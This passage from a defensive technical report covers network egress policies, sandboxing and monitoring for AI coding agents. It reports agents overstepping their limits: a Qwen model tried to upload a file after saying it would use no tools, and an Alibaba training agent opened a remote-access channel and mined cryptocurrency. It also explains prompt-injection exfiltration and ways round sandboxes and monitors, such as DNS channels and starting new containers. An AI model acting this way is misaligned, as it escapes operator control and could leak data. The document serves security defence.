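      - host: github.com
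        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: GET, path: "/example-co/shop.git/info/refs" }
          - allow: { method: POST, path: "/example-co/shop.git/git-upload-pack" }
          - allow: { method: POST, path: "/example-co/shop.git/git-receive-pack" }
    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/bin/git }
      - { path: "/usr/lib/git-core/*" }
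  packages:                    # entries 6 and 7
    endpoints:
      - host: pypi.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
      - host: files.pythonhosted.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/bin/pip }
```

`protocol: rest` makes the proxy decrypt the traffic and check every HTTP request. Without it, the proxy would let the connection through uninspected. In a path, `*` matches one segment and `**` matches any number. The `read-only` setting permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. Git needs two lines under `binaries` because its network connections are made by helper programs in a separate folder. This is hard to guess beforehand, but a refused connection makes it easy to discover.

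The policy omits four of the ten entries in the inventory. Entry 1 is inbound, and the policy covers only outbound traffic. Entry 8, for DNS, is largely unnecessary because a program that uses a proxy normally sends it the hostname and leaves the lookup to the proxy. Entry 9 is the cloud metadata service, which has a link-local address (one that works only on the local network segment). OpenShell allows exceptions to its ban on internal addresses, but not for link-local ones. The company therefore moves the saving of test logs to a process outside the sandbox, so the sandbox no longer needs entries 9 and 10. This is also safer, because a package's build script can no longer request the cloud credentials.

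### A permitted push and a refused push

Suppose the agent has fixed a bug and pushes its new branch to GitHub. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains how the proxy judges a connection, which for this push works out as follows:

1. Git's helper program tries to connect to `github.com` on port 443. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so the attempt goes to the proxy.
2. The proxy identifies the program and looks for a block that lists both this program and this destination. The `git` block does, so the connection can go ahead.
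3. The proxy decrypts the first request, a GET for `/example-co/shop.git/info/refs`, with which Git finds out what branches the repository already has. This matches a rule, and the proxy forwards it.
4. Git sends the new commits in a POST to `/example-co/shop.git/git-receive-pack`. This matches too, and GitHub creates the branch.

Suppose a package the tests need contains a malicious build script. The script uses Git to push the company's source code to `github.com/mallory/stash.git` with the package author's token. The first two steps go as before, because the program and hostname are the same. In the third step, the decrypted path begins with `/mallory/stash.git`, which matches no rule, so the proxy refuses the request before Git has sent any code. The log shows the host, path and program. An IP, DNS or server-name filter would have permitted both pushes.

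If the script had connected to GitHub without using Git, the proxy would have refused the connection at the second step, because the `git` block does not list the script's program. But a script can get around this check by starting a permitted program, as this one did. Programs written in an interpreted language also share an interpreter, so a rule that permits the interpreter covers all of them. NVIDIA's sample policy for the JavaScript registry, for example, lists both npm, the package installer, and Node, which runs npm and any other JavaScript program.

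None of this works if the agent can reach the internet without going through the proxy. *Security Architecture*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a firewall that prevents this for agents running inside GitHub's automation service. Its rules inside the agent's container redirect web traffic to a proxy called Squid, even if a program is configured to ignore proxies. Squid checks the hostname against an allowlist. Rules on the host machine then drop any traffic that has not come through Squid, except DNS lookups to chosen resolvers.

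The rules on the host matter most when an agent starts another container, a common way to escape the restrictions inside its original container. A wrapper script attaches the new container to the restricted network, and if the agent gets around the wrapper, the host still drops the traffic. If the Squid proxy crashes, connections fail instead of bypassing it. According to GitHub Next, the design fails open only if someone with administrator rights on the host deletes the host's rules.

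GitHub Next's claim that an attacker would have to defeat all three enforcement points holds for traffic to an unlisted host. However, only Squid filters by host, and the other two stop traffic from bypassing it. By default Squid checks only hostnames, so the malicious push to `github.com` would pass all three. The DNS rule stops the agent from querying an attacker's DNS server directly, but the default resolvers belong to Google and look up names under any domain, so lookups can still carry data out.

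### Parts of the profile that the policy can't hold

Even the detailed policy above is looser than the inventory. Entry 4 permits one new branch, but the rule doesn't cover the body of the push, where Git sends the branch's name. The agent could push to the main branch or include a password in a commit. Entry 2 permits only a fixed status message, but OpenShell's rules for ordinary web requests cover the method, path and query, so the message could contain anything. The company has to enforce these limits at the destination, with GitHub's branch protection and a tracker that accepts only the approved messages. The policy format also has no fields for volume, purpose or owner. The entry numbers in the file's comments are an easy way to link the policy to the inventory.

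OpenShell does examine the body of GraphQL requests to check which operation each one contains. GraphQL is a query language whose operations all go to one path, `/graphql` on GitHub, so a rule about methods and paths can't distinguish reading an issue from deleting a repository. The bug-fixing agent does not need GraphQL. Its policy omits the path, so the proxy refuses GraphQL requests.

A gateway at the tool call can enforce some of what the proxy can't. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a design in which the agent has only read access to GitHub. When the agent asks to open a pull request, the system saves the request as a file and doesn't act on it until the agent has finished. Software then checks the saved requests, for instance to limit the number of pull requests and remove access tokens from the text. A second model checks the proposed changes for leaked secrets and malicious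 code. If everything passes, a separate job with write access opens the pull request.

This restores two fields, volume and data, that the proxy's policy lost. It also means the agent never holds a credential that can change anything. The checking model may miss a well-disguised secret, but it works separately from the agent and has no write access. The main limitation is that the gateway covers only the actions that go through it. A test that sends data to a permitted host bypasses it, so the company would still need the proxy.

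People can also make mistakes when translating a profile into a policy. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers it reviewed assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in writing the policy. If someone had typed `/**` instead of the repository's path, the proxy would have let the stolen code through.

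### What current products permit by default

A team that keeps a product's default policy is using a profile the vendor wrote for its average customer. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, an agent in GitHub's automation service can contact basic infrastructure by default, including certificate authorities, package mirrors and Microsoft's servers. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime blocks unauthorized agent network connections during development by default?* (2026) describes OpenShell as refusing everything that a policy doesn't list, but the policy in its standard image already lists Claude Code, package installation and Git operations.

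Codex is stricter by default, giving commands no network access until the user changes a setting. But if the user turns on network access without also turning on a separate proxy feature, commands get unrestricted access. With both on, Codex refuses every external destination until the user allows some. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset list of 71 domains for common dependencies, which users of the cloud version can choose. The list includes `google.com`, `azure.com` and `github.com`, but the bug-fixing agent would need only two of the 71 for all its package downloads. Users can also limit the agent to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which would stop most uploads but not data hidden in a web address.

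OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the network policy for the company's own agents, which permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This policy is more careful than the preset list and much closer to a profile.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and the user normally has to approve each new host. According to Anthropic, the sandbox covers only the shell commands the agent runs, not MCP servers, the built-in web tools or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). A strict list of domains may therefore restrict much less than its author expects. Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

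Docker has moved from open network defaults towards closed ones. Its earlier sandboxes let agents contact any public address unless the user wrote a stricter policy. Its documentation called this "allowlist mode", although the term usually means blocking everything that isn't listed. Docker's *Local policy* now describes a choice of three presets, with a default-deny preset called Balanced preselected. Docker's *Policies* lists what Balanced permits: model vendors, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. The strictest preset, Locked Down, blocks even the model vendor, so the agent can't work until the user allows some hosts.

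The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* suggests starting with Balanced and widening it for each project. That is sensible for a team with no profile. The bug-fixing company has one, so it would do better to start with Locked Down and add its six hosts.

| Product | What commands can reach by default | Narrowest rule |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub agentic workflows | Basic infrastructure | Hostname, or path if the user turns on decryption |
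| NVIDIA OpenShell | Hosts for Claude Code, package installation and Git | Program, method and path |
| OpenAI Codex | Nothing | Hostname, and also method in the cloud version |
| Anthropic Claude Code | Everything, until the user turns on the sandbox | Hostname and port |
| Docker sandboxes on a user's own machine | Whatever the chosen preset permits | Hostname and port |
| AWS AgentCore with Network Firewall | Only the domains that the customer lists when setting up the firewall | Hostname |

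The same hostname can also cover different domains in different products. In GitHub's format, `github.com` covers all its subdomains, including `gist.github.com`, where anyone can publish text. In Codex's command-line version and Docker's earlier format, it covers only that exact name. A team that moves its list from GitHub to Codex may find that the agent can no longer open pull requests, because they go to `api.github.com`. Moving a list in the other direction is worse, because it permits more domains without causing an error that would alert the team.

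Policies can change even when a team stays with one product. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* warns that a user's local rules do not transfer when a sandbox moves to Docker's cloud. The cloud service now blocks all traffic by default, but Docker notes that accounts created before this change still allow everything. Choosing both the Open and Balanced presets also allows everything, because Open already permits every destination.

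### Stated and actual isolation

Some agents have no network rules to configure. In May 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compared four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer and carry out general tasks, such as sending messages and managing files. OpenClaw, the most popular, and Nanobot, a small alternative, had no network filtering. IronClaw, designed for security, had partial filtering, with a list of permitted web addresses for some tools. Only NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside an NVIDIA sandbox, filtered all its traffic. The comparison covered only four products and excluded coding agents, but each product was the most popular of its type on GitHub.

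The same researchers then attacked the agents, mostly under recommended default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. They could make every agent except NemoClaw fetch an arbitrary web page, and could make all four send messages to people who should not have received them. The tests communicated with NemoClaw through the messaging service Telegram, so its filter had to permit Telegram. The filter probably failed to stop the messages because a hostname rule can't distinguish between recipients. Restrictions on recipients have to be in the messaging tool.

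In other cases, isolation exists but falls short of its description. AgentCore's managed "Sandbox" mode, for example, allows the DNS lookups discussed earlier as a channel that inventories miss. According to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, AWS responded to the findings, which became public in March 2026, by changing its documentation to say that the mode has limited external network access rather than none. A company relying on the old description would have believed its agents were offline when they could still send data out.

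Settings can also fail without any error message. *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (InsiderLLM, November 2026) describes Mark Bartlett's tests of several ways to block an agent's network access on Linux computers. A service manager setting meant to do this let everything through for services run by an ordinary user. A firewall rule written to accept traffic from every user account except the agent's also refused the last packets of every other user's connections. These are one person's tests on a few machines, but a single attempt to reach a forbidden host would expose the first failure, and ordinary use by another account would expose the second.

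Claude Code can fail in a similar way. If its sandbox can't start because a component is missing, it runs commands without the sandbox by default. A company that depends on the sandbox has to change a setting so that Claude Code exits instead. GitHub Next's firewall handles this kind of failure better, because the agent has no connection if the proxy is missing.

### What strict rules cost

Decryption is the most intrusive measure. Every program in the container has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some can't because they accept only a particular certificate (pinning). GitHub Next gave this as a reason for reading only hostnames, although GitHub now offers decryption as an option. Anthropic describes decryption in Claude Code's sandbox as experimental. A decrypting proxy also handles source code and access tokens in readable form, so an attacker who takes it over gets far more than one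 who takes over a hostname filter. For the bug-fixing agent, decryption is worth these drawbacks at `github.com`, where anyone can hold an account, but less clearly so at `files.pythonhosted.org`, which only serves downloads.

Rules also need maintenance. OpenAI says that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error". NVIDIA recommends repeatedly running the agent, checking the log for refusals, then editing and reloading the policy. The sample coding-agent system documented in AWS's *Network architecture* allows a gentler start, because its DNS filter can log lookups outside the allowlist before the team switches it to blocking them.

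When an administrator removes a permission from a running OpenShell sandbox, the proxy applies the new policy to the next HTTP request but does not interrupt raw streams that are already open, such as connections that skip inspection. An administrator who sees an agent misbehave should therefore stop the sandbox rather than rely on editing the policy.

Some legitimate tasks will fail under any of these designs. In Claude Code's sandbox, plain SSH and most database programs can't connect even to permitted hosts, because they ignore the settings that direct traffic to the proxy. GitHub Next's firewall also drops SSH, and Docker blocks UDP traffic without letting users make exceptions. If the bug-fixing agent's tests needed a database on another machine, they would probably fail until the company moved the database into the container.

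A common quick fix for a failing command is to exclude it from the sandbox, which gives it the user's full network access. Claude Code can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. In its ordinary mode, it asks the user first, but a rule that already approves all `curl` commands also approves retrying one outside the sandbox. A permission granted to avoid repeated prompts can therefore cancel the network restriction. Administrators can turn these retries off.

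A company can also avoid broken tasks by having a person approve each unfamiliar host. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) cites data showing that users accept 93% of agents' approval requests. That figure doesn't show how many of the requests deserved approval, but someone who clicks "yes" that often is unlikely to examine an unfamiliar hostname closely. A written profile lets the company settle the ordinary cases in advance, so people have fewer requests to review.

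A command denylist, which permits everything except known dangers, often fails because many commands can produce the same effect. Chen and Lin found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real command denylists did not fully block the operations they targeted. The tests covered only file operations, so these figures do not measure how often firewall rules fail, but the same problem applies to network access. If a company forbids its agent to run `curl`, the agent can still open a connection through Python, Git or a package installer, whereas a rule at the proxy applies to all of them.

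A proxy with a list of forbidden destinations would have a related weakness, because an attacker can register a new domain at any time. Models can also produce addresses that nobody would think to forbid. InsiderLLM describes users' reports that agents running Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models tried to fetch files from invented addresses in Alibaba's cloud storage. A team could add those addresses to a denylist after the first such report, but a default-deny proxy would have refused the first attempt.

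## Detecting departures from the profile

The bug-fixing company's proxy logs every connection, permitted or refused. Monitoring means finding the log entries that a person should look at. Refusals are the obvious place to start because each one is a departure from the profile, although some will be legitimate traffic that the profile omits. But the proxy also permits some requests that the company wouldn't want, such as a push containing a password, and checking only refusals would miss them.

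### Comparing traffic with a profile or with past behaviour

Monitoring software can compare traffic with a written profile or with a statistical baseline of the agent's past behaviour. The statistical approach goes back to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who hypothesised in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) that someone exploiting a computer's weaknesses would use it abnormally, so software could detect break-ins by looking for unusual patterns in its audit records. Denning's model keeps a statistical description of each user's normal behaviour and updates it as new records arrive. Denning called these descriptions profiles, but unlike a network profile, which states what ought to happen, they are computed from past activity.

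One of Denning's tests treats an observation as abnormal if it lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's pushes to GitHub average 40 KB, with a standard deviation of 20 KB. A push of 5 MB would be 248 standard deviations above the mean. The profile would permit it, because entry 4 limits the number of pushes but not their size.

Statistical detection depends heavily on what the baseline covers. If it covered all the container's traffic, with a mean of 120 MB and a standard deviation of 60 MB, an extra 5 MB would be less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and nobody would notice it among the package downloads. A profile therefore also improves detection, because it divides the traffic into entries that can each have their own baseline.

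Comparing an agent's behaviour with a profile requires no history, so it works from the agent's first run. It can also catch behaviour that has been wrong from the beginning.

| Event | Comparison with the profile | Comparison with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uploads a file to an unfamiliar storage service | Detects it | Detects it if past runs never used the service |
| A test library has sent telemetry since the first run | Detects it | Misses it, because it is part of normal traffic |
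| The agent pushes 5 MB to the permitted repository | Misses it, unless the entry limits the size | Detects it |
| The agent puts a password in an ordinary-looking commit | Misses it | Misses it |
| The tests need a package from a new, legitimate registry | False alarm | False alarm |

The telemetry example is fairly harmless, but a baseline learned from overeager agents will also treat worse behaviour as normal. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found that none of the access-control papers it reviewed addresses this kind of overreach. If the baseline keeps updating, an agent that uploads slightly more each week may also shift it without ever triggering an alert.

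Neither method catches the password in the commit, because the host, the program and the volume are all ordinary. To catch it, the software would need to identify the data or trace where it came from.

### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned detector that tracks where data came from. The paper gives an example that no list of permitted recipients can handle. An office assistant has a legitimate contact called Lily, whom users sometimes ask it to email. In one attack, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but a hidden instruction tells the agent to send Lily a message that the attacker wrote. A list that includes Lily allows the attack, while one that omits her also blocks the emails users ask the agent to send her.

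For every argument in a tool call, Agent-Sentry records which earlier message or tool result supplied the value, and whether the model copied it, derived it or made it up. It then checks each call that would change something outside the agent, in up to three stages:

1. A classifier examines the order of the calls and the sources of their arguments. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. It never interprets the text that the agent has read, so the wording of a hidden instruction can't persuade it.
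2. If the call is ambiguous, the software looks up values such as recipients and account numbers in an allowlist built from past legitimate runs. It allows the call only if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources. The list leaves out web addresses and message text, which change too often.
3. A language model judges any remaining calls by comparing them with the user's request.

In the attack, Lily's address comes from a tool result that an outsider could have influenced, so the first two stages leave the call undecided. The language model then blocks it because the user never asked to email anyone. With the better of the two classifiers that Sequeira and colleagues built, only 3.1% of decisions reach the language model, which keeps the average delay per run below a tenth of a second.

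In Sequeira and colleagues' headline result, the rules and allowlist stopped 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. They were fitted to the same runs on which they were tested, to match competing systems whose policies also covered the whole benchmark. When the researchers tested the same version on runs that had not been used for fitting, it stopped 93.2% of injections but allowed only 87.1% of harmless runs.

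The effect was larger when the work changed more. Sequeira and colleagues also trained the software on 5,380 runs from their own benchmark, then tested it on two older benchmarks. It still stopped over 90% of attacks, but allowed only 64.4% or 79.1% of harmless runs, depending on the classifier. This was partly because users in the older benchmarks often let the agent take details such as an account number from a file. The software had been trained on more specific requests, so it tended to misclassify this as an injection.

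Agent-Sentry's design also limits what it can catch. It counts a training run as harmless if nobody had planted an instruction, so any actions that went beyond the agent's task would become part of the baseline. It relies on the agent to report the source of each value, although it checks some of these reports against the text. A fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one could still get an attacker's account number past the language model. Like other checks on tool calls, Agent-Sentry can't track what a package installer does after it starts.

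### The upload attempt that Cohere reported

Sequeira and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy unless someone has planted instructions in what it reads. But a model can attempt a suspicious upload with no apparent attacker. On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Companies often choose such models to keep their data in-house.

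*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes Cohere's test of the model on a Microsoft benchmark that measures how well agents do security analysts' work. The task was to write a rule to detect malicious file downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but it then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read the DNS settings. Finally, it tried to upload a test string to a storage bucket in Alibaba's cloud and to check whether the upload had worked. The attempt failed because the sandbox had no internet connection. Cohere pointed out that the request would have reached the server from a developer's laptop with ordinary network access.

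Cohere reported the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests. When Cohere reran the same prompt, the model wrote a correct rule. A team that tested the model a few hundred times before using it would very probably have seen nothing wrong.

Cohere then looked for a trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own network command and sampling hundreds of completions. Between 23% and 36% of them contained the cloud metadata address, 169.254.169.254. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials, though its sandbox had none. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

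Outside researchers suggested a less sinister explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated environments, and if Alibaba's routinely stored files in its own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. According to The Indian Express, critics also objected that the later tests steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* compares the model in those tests to an advanced autocomplete, finishing a network command after seeing many in training. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such help.

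The objection is right that the percentages can't serve as rates for ordinary use, because they measure where the model directs a network command that someone else has begun. The original attempt doesn't depend on the percentages.

After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces and a script for reproducing the behaviour. One researcher who examined the traces concluded that the model can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had deliberately planted a way to take users' data. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang said Cohere had seen its own models exploit shortcuts in training and get creative about leaving their sandboxes.

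Cohere has a commercial interest in the finding. The broadcaster CNA notes that Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with open-weight models such as Qwen. In the same post, Cohere asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers. This interest is a good reason to check Cohere's evidence, and others can do so using the published traces. Nobody has ruled out the alternative, but a training habit seems the more likely explanation because the upload contained only a test string and other users have reported invented addresses in Alibaba's storage.

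### Responding before anyone knows the cause

If the bug-fixing agent made the same attempt, the company could act without settling whether the model was repeating a habit, doing what its maker intended or following a customer's hidden instruction. The Beijing server is not in the profile, so the proxy would refuse the connection. Staff would stop the run, preserve its records, and search the logs of other runs for the same host. If they found that an earlier connection had succeeded, they would replace every credential that run's container had held.

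The cause affects what the company does next. A training habit might justify changing models or reporting the fault to the model's maker, while a hidden instruction would lead the company to the customer who wrote it. Those decisions can take weeks. Stopping the run immediately delays one bug fix, whereas the company could lose its source code if it waits.

### How many alerts are real

This policy is affordable only if false alarms are rare. Consider a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week, the size Cohere used to illustrate its finding, and assume the following:

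- One action in 100,000 is an unwanted departure, which is the upper limit of Cohere's rate and gives 100 a week.
- The detector catches 95% of them.
- Each of the other 9,999,900 actions has the same small chance, f, of causing a false alarm.

The share of alerts that are real is then 95 / (95 + 9,999,900 × f).

| False-alarm rate (f) | Real alerts a week | False alarms a week | Share of alerts that are real |
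|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 95 | About 100 | 48.7% |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of ordinary actions, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false because ordinary actions outnumber departures by about 100,000 to one. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the alerts in the first row take about 840 hours a week, enough work for 21 full-time staff, and those in the last row take about 16 hours. Even catching all 100 departures would raise the share of real alerts in the first row to only 1.0%.

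The number of departures is the least certain assumption. News reports describe a single unprompted upload attempt. If the rate is estimated from one event in 100,000 calls, a 95% confidence interval for the weekly number would run from about 3 to 560. With 560 departures a week, about 5% of the alerts in the first row would be real. The third assumption is too simple, because false alarms come in groups. One new dependency might trigger the same alert in hundreds of runs, and staff who group alerts by host and program can deal with all of them at once.

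The same arithmetic applies to Agent-Sentry. If one run in 1,000 contained an injection that would succeed, 100,000 runs would include 100 attacks. At the rates measured on unseen runs, Agent-Sentry would stop about 93 of them and block nearly 12,900 harmless runs, so only 0.7% of the runs it blocked would be attacks. Because Agent-Sentry blocks actions, each false alarm also interrupts someone's work.

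A tight profile can lower the false-alarm rate because it lists ordinary behaviour in advance. A statistical detector has to estimate whether an unfamiliar host is legitimate, whereas comparison with a profile causes a false alarm only when the profile omits something legitimate. The 0.001% rate in the last row is still hard to reach, because no more than one ordinary action in 100,000 may fall outside the profile. If each action made one connection and 0.6% of connections went to hosts the team had never observed, as in the Good–Turing example, a profile based on that example's log could produce 60,000 false alarms a week.

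Adding hosts to the list of expected hosts would reduce the number of alerts, but departures will go undetected if the list is too broad. It is better to make the agent's legitimate behaviour more regular. The company can turn off telemetry, pin the versions of the agent's packages, and install them before the agent starts. Each of these removes traffic that would otherwise need a rule or cause an alert.

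The metadata address that appeared in Cohere's tests is a good example. In the bug-fixing agent's original inventory, the harness contacted this address on every run, so a malicious request would have differed from a normal one only in the process that sent it. The company has since moved log saving outside the sandbox. Nothing inside the sandbox now has a legitimate reason to contact the address, so an alert on every attempt should cause almost no false alarms.

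### Tracing a connection to its cause

Even a correct alert may not show that an agent caused the traffic. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes an example from the training of an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security incident, such as an outside break-in or a mistake in the egress rules.

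The violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system records and training traces. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had initiated the actions. In one case it had opened an unauthorised remote-access channel to an outside machine. The agent had not been prompted to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team responded by tightening the agent's restrictions and improving its training.

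The firewall detected the problem before the training measurements did, and without a baseline of ROME's behaviour. But it did not record which agent or task was responsible. Matching timestamps identified the source partly because the violations recurred. If hundreds of agents were running on a server at once, the timestamp of a single attempt like Qwen's could match any of them.

An investigator therefore needs records that already connect the traffic to a run. Suppose the bug-fixing company's proxy refuses a connection to `paste.example.net`. The following fields would be enough to begin an investigation:

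| Field | Example | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Time, from synchronised clocks | 14:03:22 UTC | Proxy and harness |
| Run identifier | 8841 | Proxy and harness |
| Task and requester | Bug report 5127, customer 310 | Harness |
| Versions of the model, harness and policy | Policy 12, with the model and harness versions | Harness |
| Tool call and its full arguments | Call 17, a command to install a package | Harness |
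| Content the model had read before the call | The report and the results of calls 1 to 16 | Harness |
| Process and the processes that started it | `curl`, from a build script, from `pip` | Sandbox |
| Destination, with the method and path if visible | `paste.example.net`, port 443 | Proxy |
| Credential used, by its identifier only | None | Proxy |
| Volume sent and received | No request data sent | Proxy |
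| Decision and matching profile entry | Refused, no entry | Proxy |

Here the process field suggests that a package's build script chose the destination, so the next step is to examine the package and find every other run that installed it. If the model had written the `curl` command, the investigator would search everything the model had read for the hostname. Finding it in the customer's report would point to prompt injection. If the hostname appeared nowhere, the model probably generated it, as critics think Qwen did, although an attacker can disguise a hostname by splitting or encoding it.

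The run identifier is the most important field because it links the proxy's log to the harness's. The proxy can't read it from ordinary traffic, so the company has to give each run its own proxy credential or network address. Credentials can't distinguish agents that share one, as OpenAI's did. Outside investigators have even less information, so Hugging Face could trace its intruder only by comparing credentials with OpenAI.

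The proxy's log should also be stored where the agent can't write to it, which rules out the bucket that holds the agent's test logs. The model's written reasoning is worth keeping as a clue to the cause of a departure, but it can't replace a record of the traffic. For example, an investigator who had only Qwen's reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model used no tools.

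## Agents whose destinations cannot be listed in advance

The bug-fixing agent contacts the same few hosts on every run, so a network profile suits it. Suppose the company also wants an agent that recommends software libraries, and a developer asks it to find a replacement for an ageing date-handling library. The agent searches the web, reads documentation and forum threads, follows links to sites that nobody at the company has heard of, and then checks the candidates against the company's private code. The company cannot list those sites in advance because finding them is much of the agent's job.

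Some agents' destinations cannot be listed in advance, which is the main objection to calling the profile a prerequisite. A list based on past runs would probably block a forum thread that has the answer the agent needs, while a list that permits every website also permits an attacker's. Listing is also difficult because, as Tran and colleagues point out, agents start sub-agents and call new tools while they run. Users face a similar dilemma with files. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a review of 290 public misuse reports, which found that agents' users routinely have to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval.

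A company cannot list in advance every host that some agents will contact, so it has to leave the host field in their profiles open. It can still restrict the other fields.

### Describing the role

A profile can state how an agent may obtain an address instead of which addresses it may use. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. Meta suggests limiting the assistant's web requests to addresses that trusted sources return, so that it can't visit an address it has composed itself. This blocks the easiest way to steal data with a web request, which is to write the data into the address.

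The library agent needs a looser rule because it has to follow links on pages that nobody has vetted. Its role might be to read public pages that its search service returns or that those pages link to, without logging in or submitting forms. An attacker could still extract a secret with a page of 64 links and a hidden instruction to follow the ones that encode it. Each choice would reveal log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so 22 clicks would be enough to reveal a 128-bit key. The role description therefore protects the company's secrets only if the part of the agent that browses has no access to them.

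### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it changes state or communicates externally. Property C is broader than the trifecta's external communication because it includes actions such as deleting a file. If a task needs all three, the agent should not run autonomously, and at a minimum a person or another reliable check must validate what it does. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context window (the text the model can currently draw on).

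Meta classifies a web research assistant as [AC] because it sends many requests to arbitrary addresses and processes whatever comes back. It must therefore work without private data. Meta would run its browser in a restrictive sandbox with no saved logins, limit its access to private information beyond the initial prompt, and tell the user how their data might be shared.

The library agent can follow this while it browses, but the exception for the prompt creates a risk. A developer might ask for a replacement for "the version with the security hole that our payment servers still run", and a malicious page could then cause the agent to reveal that sentence. Developers would have to leave out of their questions anything they would not post on a public forum.

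The comparison with private code is harder because it adds property B. Meta allows a one-way switch, in which an agent starts as [AC] and loses its outside communication when it gains access to internal systems. After the switch, a hidden instruction from a web page may still be in the context window, but the agent has no direct way to send the code out. The instruction could still affect the agent's report, for example by adding an image whose address contains a line of source code, so the company has to remove links and images from the report. If the agent needs to look something up on the web during the comparison, it has to start a new session without the code.

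The rule is a good first test because a team can apply it to a design in a few minutes. It doesn't measure how sensitive the data is or how much damage an action could do, and it targets only the worst results of prompt injection. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or spam. For example, removing property B would not have stopped the agents in the AISI incident.

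### Planning before reading

A more thorough way to split an agent is to separate the model that makes decisions from the model that reads untrusted text. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, and Google DeepMind developed it into a system called CaMeL. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
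2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from an untrusted page or message, the interpreter asks a quarantined model to extract it. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

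In one example, the plan reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends him a message about a meeting. An attacker who writes in the channel can't add a step to the plan, but could get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The policy can catch this because the address is labelled as coming from an untrusted source.

Tracking data through a program in this way is called information-flow control, and it allows a rule that needs no list of hosts. The library agent could send a request to any website as long as every value used to build the request is public. It could use an address copied from a search result, but not one that contained a line of private code. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can leak data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block the message because of where its contents came from.

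Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check rules about the order of steps before the agent runs. Their software turns the plan into a model of all its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner gets the offending path and tries to repair the plan. Meta's one-way switch would be a natural rule to check in this way:

AG(read_code → AG ¬fetch_page)

AG means "at every point on every path", so the formula forbids fetching a web page at any step after the plan reads private code. The model of the plan is deliberately conservative about loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

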